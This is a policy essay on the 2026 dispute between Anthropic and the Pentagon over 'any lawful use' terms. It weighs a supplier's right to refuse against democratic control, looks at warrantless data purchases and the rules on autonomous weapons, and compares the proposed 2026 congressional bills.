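The difference between a refusal and a veto depends on how well other suppliers can meet the government's needs, so it shrinks as one supplier's lead grows. Alexander accepts this, and thinks the national security objection might have force if no other AI companies existed.

Russ Roberts, Ball's host on EconTalk, argued that a company that built a better nuclear warhead than the government's own would surely not be free to withhold it over a disagreement about the reason for a war. Ball thinks nuclear weapons are a poor analogy for AI, but he accepted the point about contracts and imagined an AI company that allowed its models to be used only in wars declared by Congress. The United States has fought many wars that Congress never declared, so a sole supplier with that rule would have real influence over when the country fights.

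Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would have different effects if it had no competitors. A military without autonomous weapons can keep a person in charge of each strike and still fight, though perhaps more slowly. A refusal would matter more for surveillance. Ball explains that agencies can already buy location data and browsing records, but people have to analyse them, so agencies save that effort for important targets. Advanced AI would be like having tens of millions of extra analysts. If only one company could supply it, that company's refusal would largely determine whether mass surveillance happened.

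A large lead would make the argument for deference much stronger, but it would also make a government with access to the model much more powerful. Thompson himself is uneasy about this, because many safeguards against surveillance turned out to be only the effort it took. The better conclusion is that Congress should decide whether the government gets access, rather than one company or a defence secretary. Congress could impose a duty to serve and attach its own limits.

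No company had that kind of lead in February 2026, when a Pentagon official described Anthropic's rivals as just behind in specialised government work.

### If the government already depends on the model

Claude came much closer to meeting this condition. The military used it in the attack on Iran within hours of Hegseth's announcement, according to The Argument. US Central Command relied on Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the military for up to six months, even though it forbade other contractors to use it. Anthropic raised this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

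Lin's suggestion that the Pentagon could "just stop" was therefore somewhat hasty. When a customer cannot switch in time, a sudden withdrawal acts as a temporary veto, as Musk's refusal near Crimea did for one night. A notice period largely solves this problem, and Anthropic had offered to keep its models available during a handover. Wiblin says the existing contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly. He adds that by late March the Pentagon had accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.

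Dependence could cause a worse problem if a supplier waited until the military relied on its model and then added new restrictions. The America First Policy Institute's argument would be persuasive against a company that did this. Here the limits were in the contract from the start, and the Pentagon wanted to change it. As Alexander argues in his Astral Codex Ten post, a military may reasonably refuse to be constrained by contract clauses, but then it shouldn't sign contracts that contain them.

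Still, the military will need newer models, so it has to negotiate again every year or two. A supplier with no close competitor could ask for more each time.

### If the company had different values

Readers who admire Anthropic's two limits can test the principle by imagining limits they would hate. A provider might forbid a health agency to use its model to plan vaccinations, or a police force to use it to trace illegal guns. In a real case, Ronnie Barrett refused to service rifles for the Los Angeles police. Someone who defends Anthropic on the principle that companies may refuse the state must also defend Barrett's right to refuse.

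Some of Anthropic's supporters in court seem to have reasoned this way. Chambers describes a brief from the Freedom Economy Business Association and a group of values-led investors. Investor Advocates for Social Justice joined it, according to the court docket. The American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians signed other briefs for the company. These groups would disagree about which government requests a company ought to refuse, but they could agree that the state should not punish a company for refusing.

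The right to refuse without punishment passes this test, but some refusals threaten democratic control more than others. Withholding a product to change an unrelated law pressures elected officials in a way that restricting the product's use does not. Anthropic restricted what the Pentagon could do with Claude, whereas Barrett withheld rifles and repairs because officials supported a ban on civilian ownership, which had nothing to do with how the police used his products.

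It also matters whether suppliers agree. One eccentric owner cannot stop a vaccination programme if other companies will help. When nearly every manufacturer refused to supply drugs for executions, states struggled to carry them out. A few companies lead in AI, and if their executives share an outlook, their separate refusals could together amount to a veto. That would be a problem for democratic control even if their outlook were good.

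### Power in the hands of a few executives

More fundamentally, Thompson worries that closed AI systems give their owners enormous power. He does not trust Amodei's judgment on national security, and warns that letting an unelected executive decide how such capabilities are used leads to an "even more despotic future". If only closed systems existed, he would rather the US government held the power, though he prefers open models that spread it more widely.

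He is right that voters have no control over Amodei, but Amodei's power to refuse is smaller than the Pentagon's power to command. Amodei could keep Claude out of a surveillance programme, but he could not start one or order a strike. The Pentagon can do both, and an any-lawful-use term means one fewer outside party can refuse to cooperate. A surveillance programme that once needed thousands of analysts could fail if many of them refused or complained. If a model does the work, a handful of officials may be enough to run the programme, so deferring to the government also concentrates power.

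A company's influence is more worrying when it builds its limits into the model. Ball describes OpenAI's approach as relying on a system that could judge during use whether a request amounts to domestic mass surveillance, and decline it if so. In an exaggerated version of that future, he says, "the machine will decide" what counts as surveillance. Anyone who worries about unaccountable executives should prefer a limit written in a contract to one hidden in a model's training.

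### Is it inconsistent to favour regulation and defend refusal?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin, who has called for more government oversight of AI for years, took this as a charge of hypocrisy. He replies that "government control" covers very different things. Someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes from drivers. Similarly, someone can want safety rules for training AI without supporting mass surveillance.

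The answer works well for people who want Congress to pass general rules for every developer. They can object to the Pentagon's conduct because it singled out one company without such rules. They can also consistently support both safety regulation and Anthropic's contract, since both restrict dangerous uses of AI and the Pentagon wanted to remove a restriction.

It works less well for anyone who used to argue that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own limits but is now content for Anthropic to do so. Wiblin acknowledges that people can face a real conflict between the process they prefer and the result they want. His example is someone who thinks cities should control zoning but lives under a mayor who blocks all new housing. Having to weigh the two does not make that person a hypocrite. But people who side with the company only when they like its limits have given up the principle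 that The Argument was defending.

### The facts that decide it

A refusal's effect on democratic control depends mainly on whether the government can get the same work done elsewhere in the time it has. If it can, it may pay more and get lower quality, but elected officials still decide what the military does. If it can't, the company is making a public decision, and a legislature has good reason to take over that decision.

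The second is whether the supplier can interrupt work already under way, or add conditions once the customer depends on it. Military planners are right to fear either power, even when the supplier has competitors.

The third is whether a law passed in advance requires the company to serve. A company that disobeyed such a law would be defying a democratic decision, whereas one that refuses a contract term has ordinarily just failed to agree.

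On all three, the facts of February 2026 favoured Anthropic's freedom to refuse. Other developers accepted the Pentagon's term, Anthropic could not disable the deployed model and offered a handover, and Congress had not required any company to accept every lawful use. Replacing Claude was still slow and difficult. If no other developer had been close behind, the Pentagon's supporters would have had a much better case for a law requiring Anthropic to serve, but not for punishing it without one.

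## Is existing law a sufficient limit, and who should fill its gaps?

The Pentagon replied to Anthropic that the law already limits what it may do with a model. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, summarises the Pentagon's position as being that obeying the law is the government's job, so suppliers don't need to build the rules into their products. A contract term allowing any lawful use therefore protects the public only as well as the law does, and the law limits surveillance and autonomous weapons less than many people probably assume.

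### Buying data without a warrant

*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic, explains how an agency can learn Americans' past locations without asking a judge. The groups are advocates, but some of their best evidence comes from the agencies' own memos and letters.

A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their phone apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The code sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold them to military customers. Other data brokers build profiles of individuals by combining information from apps and websites with credit and public records, and agencies buy access to these profiles. With one product, Locate X, an analyst can draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and see where else one of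 them has been.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. The NSA and other parts of the Pentagon have bought records that can reveal which websites people visit.

If police demand a week of someone's location records from a phone company, they need a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that this is a search under the Fourth Amendment. Buying similar data avoids the requirement for several reasons:

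- The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what agencies can demand from communications and computing companies, but it doesn't cover data brokers.
- The Pentagon maintains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) doesn't cover purchases either.
- In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect some records that people share with a business. *Carpenter* limited that rule, but the Defense Intelligence Agency considers *Carpenter* a narrow decision that does not address purchases.

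The Pentagon's own rules add few limits. A 2016 manual lets the department collect publicly available information about Americans if it reasonably believes the information is necessary for its work, and the manual counts anything for sale to the public as publicly available.

Some lawyers think the Pentagon is wrong about the Constitution. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued in an interview for *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) that using AI for mass surveillance of Americans conflicts with the Fourth Amendment. He accepted that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has dealt with the question directly. Until one of them does, calling the practice "lawful" partly means that no court has yet ruled against it.

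### What AI adds

The location data that agencies buy often has no names attached. An analyst can work out who owns a phone from where it is at night and during working hours, but doing this for thousands of phones takes a long time. An AI system can do it much faster and add each person's browsing records and social media posts, so an agency can learn much more even if the data it buys is the same.

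AI also removes the shortage of analysts that Ball described. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, gives the example of a model that understands all 22 Arabic dialects, which very few linguists can do. Legislators had less need to forbid surveillance of everyone when no agency could afford the staff to carry it out.

Mistakes also matter more at that scale. US police have wrongfully arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken face recognition matches, according to the ACLU and CDT. If an AI system screened every American and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag more than 300,000 people.

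### Who decides what is lawful in secret?

If a programme is secret, the government's own lawyers usually decide first whether it is lawful. The NSA collected call records for years on this basis. The statute let the government demand records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, and the government secretly interpreted this to include records of virtually every American phone call, because a few might be useful later. One of the law's main drafters told a court that he had never meant it to allow this.

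Courts can correct such readings only if someone brings a case. People who sue must show that the government probably watched them, which is hard when the programme is classified. Even if they find public evidence, the government can argue that hearing the case would reveal state secrets. In some criminal cases, investigators have also reconstructed the trail of evidence to hide where it came from. A provider that accepts any lawful use might therefore support a programme for years before a court rules it illegal.

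The danger in Anthropic's case should not be overstated. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that such work would be outside the Pentagon's traditional role. Toh replied that the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and that both foreign surveillance and purchased data inevitably include information about Americans.

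Anthropic's own limit also allowed Claude to be used on a good deal of surveillance data. The ACLU and CDT cite reporting that the company did not object to using Claude on information collected under FISA. One FISA programme has nearly 300,000 foreign targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including messages between those targets and Americans.

### What the rules on autonomous weapons require

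The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition.

The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Toh explained that it sets up a process for senior officials to review such weapons and decide whether to approve them. Congress recently required the Pentagon to notify it when waiving safeguards on autonomous weapons, and to give the reason and duration. Toh called this "the bare minimum".

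The directive is also only Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can revise without asking Congress. The president's June order to update it shows that the rules can change while a contract is running. Under a plain any-lawful-use term, a change that permitted more uses would immediately expand what the Pentagon could do with the model.

The law of war is harder to change. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Toh doubted that fully autonomous weapons could meet these requirements. If he is right, the law already forbids much of what Anthropic refused to support, and Anthropic's limit denied the Pentagon very little that it could lawfully do. But the Pentagon itself decides whether a weapon complies before using it, and an independent body may not review that decision until after people have died, if ever.

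International rules may eventually help fill the gaps in existing law. In November 2026 governments agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons, a subject of UN talks in Geneva since 2014, but they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding commitments, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

### Three reasons for a company limit

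A supplier might refuse a lawful use because its product is unreliable, because the law has not caught up with the technology, or because it does not want to take part in something it thinks is wrong. A supplier is much better placed to judge some of these reasons than others, but people often fail to distinguish them.

Suppliers know the most about reliability because they have seen their models fail in tests that no customer has run. Castro, who works at a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to set the limits, but he accepts that a company may reasonably consider its product too unreliable for some battlefield uses. He points out that aerospace and cybersecurity contractors routinely set operating limits.

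The supplier's judgment should not be final, since the military knows more about combat. A limit based on unreliability should also be temporary. If a company says its model makes too many mistakes to choose targets, it should be able to say what test result would change its mind.

A company is in a weaker position when it argues that the law lags behind technology. It may notice before legislators do that a new model makes a kind of surveillance cheap, and it can usefully warn them. But training models gives it no special insight into how a country should balance privacy against intelligence gathering. A gap in the law may also be deliberate. Senator Ron Wyden has been asking about the Pentagon's data purchases since at least 2022, and Congress still hasn't banned them. Congress could have chosen not to ban them or failed to act, and Anthropic has no authority to decide which.

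Only the company can say what it is willing to take part in. Castro mentions a group of companies that pledged not to weaponise general-purpose robots, and their pledge is legitimate even if nobody proves them right. But one company's unwillingness to take part gives a competitor no reason to refuse.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, call Anthropic's stand "primarily posturing" and suggest that a reputation for morality could be worth more to the company than the contracts it lost. They may be right about its motives, but a company can decline a sale even if its motives are mixed.

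A company therefore has the strongest case for overriding a buyer's judgment when its product is unreliable. A gap in the law is mainly a reason to ask Congress to act, and a company that is unwilling to take part has a reason not to sell.

### Why company limits are a poor substitute for law

The limits that companies set are often vague. Duffy asked what Anthropic would do if it found that its software ran 90% of the country's licence plate readers, or that large data brokers preferred it to other tools. Either might count as mass surveillance, even though no single customer had set out to monitor the whole country. A limit in the Pentagon's contract also might not stop the Pentagon from buying profiles that a broker had built with Claude.

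A company can change its limits whenever it likes. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example of the AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) notes that Anthropic had also recently retreated from commitments in its main safety policy. Castro adds that people will treat a safeguard as negotiable if contract pressure can remove it.

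Companies also set different limits, so an agency can choose the supplier with the fewest. Sanders and Schneier report that users prefer the best models to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times in ten. The Pentagon has also deployed dozens of open-weight models, often under licences that permit government use.

Finally, a provider may not know whether a customer is keeping its promise. The Center for American Progress considers Anthropic's stand admirable but doubts that the company could detect violations on classified systems. It concludes that usage policies are unlikely to restrain governments and that Congress needs to put limits into law.

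Company limits can still help while Congress decides, because a contract can restrict a new use within weeks and a statute may take years. Castro also argues that overlapping safeguards are normal in dangerous industries and could make the military's own controls more robust. Given the objections, though, a voter who wants to prevent AI surveillance shouldn't rely on a supplier to do it.

### The 2026 bills

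In June 2026 Democratic senators introduced several bills on military AI, including three that would set different limits. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, Mark Kelly the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets Pentagon policy.

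| Proposal | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand's bill | Banned, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships from incoming attacks | The Pentagon could not use AI to track or profile US persons in the country, or identify them across datasets, with exceptions such as specific, credible threats |
| Kelly's bill | Allowed if they preserve "ultimate human responsibility"; the Pentagon's testing director must certify those that can work unsupervised | No specific rule |
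| Schiff's bill | Allowed if a designated commander keeps ultimate control over the use of force | The Pentagon could not use AI to track people's locations in the country without a court order or other legal basis, or to obtain Americans' personal data from brokers |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Allowed, with human supervision, a way to intervene, and the directive's review process written into law | AI monitoring, tracking and profiling of individuals in the country banned, but in less specific terms than some rival bills |

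Only Gillibrand's bill comes close to Anthropic's position on weapons. Kelly's bill requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer might argue that a weapon designed to work without a radio link complies even though nobody can call it back.

An exception could undo much of Schiff's surveillance rules, which otherwise look strict. The rules do not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a program that searches location data by itself might well be such a system. The exception is probably meant for harmless machines, but a government lawyer would have good reason to argue that it covers such a program.

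The bills mainly cover the Pentagon, although Schiff's would also bind agencies that receive Pentagon data. The FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement also buy Americans' data, and could mostly keep doing so. To close that gap, Congress would have to regulate data purchases by any agency, whatever software it uses.

The committee's version had the best chance of becoming law. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows another Democratic bill, by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and included substantial parts of Kelly's. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) also describes Kelly's contribution. The text would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but, unlike Gillibrand's bill, not from choosing nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon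 to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's bill would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill repeats the directive's undefined phrase, though the new design rules make it more specific. Under the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement on its own. Much would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget it had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

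Congress had still not finished the defence bill in October. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reports. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked both chambers' committees to guarantee that service members make the final decision to use lethal autonomous weapons. By mid-October the full House had passed a bill, but the Senate had only its committee's version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists no Senate step after a 27 July motion to begin considering the bill. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include AI limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use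 of AI* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

A statute restricting particular uses of AI would have a large advantage over any contract. A use that Congress has banned is no longer lawful, so the ban would automatically narrow every contract term that permits "any lawful use." OpenAI, Google and xAI would not have to renegotiate their contracts, and the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers.

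Secrecy would still be a problem, because government lawyers would decide what words such as "track" and "profile" mean. Gillibrand's bill partly addresses this. It would require a senior official to approve each high-risk use of AI in writing. The Pentagon would also normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category of such uses, which would give someone outside the executive branch a chance to object.

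### A duty to serve with published safety limits

Congress could instead require frontier model providers to sell to government agencies, but let them refuse uses for which published tests show that a model is unsafe. This would resemble the rule for nuclear fuel, under which railroads had to carry any material that met the safety agencies' standards. Providers could still refuse because a model was unreliable, but not because they disapproved of a lawful use.

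The plan needs safety standards that don't yet exist, although some work has begun. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the previous year's defence act required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models. Kelly's bill would give the Pentagon's testing director 18 months to publish standards for AI in autonomous weapons. But in both cases the Pentagon would write the standards for its own purchases, so an independent agency would be a better choice.

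Published tests would also do little to limit surveillance. A model that accurately profiled every American would pass a reliability test, and its accuracy would make it more dangerous. A duty to serve would therefore be risky unless Congress wrote surveillance rules first.

### Notice and continuity

A more modest law could require a provider to give several months' notice before withdrawing a model or adding restrictions, and bar it from interrupting an operation under way. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude, which suggests roughly how long the notice should be. A similar rule for private customers would have helped Windsurf, which got five days' notice before it lost access to some Claude models.

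This would address the military's most reasonable fear without deciding which uses a company must support. It would be a small burden for a careful provider, since Anthropic offered a handover voluntarily. The main difficulty would arise if a provider discovered a serious danger in its own model, so the law would need an exception for emergencies.

Gillibrand's bill would give contractors 72 hours to report stolen model weights or tampering with a model's training data or safety filters, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying new behaviour. These reports would help the Pentagon judge whether it can trust a model. But contractors would not have to report an ordinary decision to stop selling, so the duty would not guarantee continued supply.

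### Protection from retaliation

Congress could also protect companies that refuse a contract term. Sanders and Schneier want stronger legal protections around government purchasing, and Castro argues that supply chain designations and the Defense Production Act do not exist to force companies to accept terms they have rejected. None of them spells out a rule. Congress could amend Section 4713 so that openly stating a contract limit cannot count as manipulating a product, which Judge Henderson thought was already the law. It could also require officials to complete their risk analysis before announcing a designation, except in a real emergency.

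Agencies could still buy from someone else and exclude a supplier that sabotaged its products or hid what those products do. The protection would be imperfect, because officials might disguise a punishment as an ordinary purchasing decision. It also would not restrict surveillance by an agency that found a willing supplier.

Protection from retaliation would fit well with a duty to give notice. A company could refuse a contract term without risking its other business, and the government would have time to find a replacement. Congress could pass both without agreeing on which military uses of AI are acceptable.
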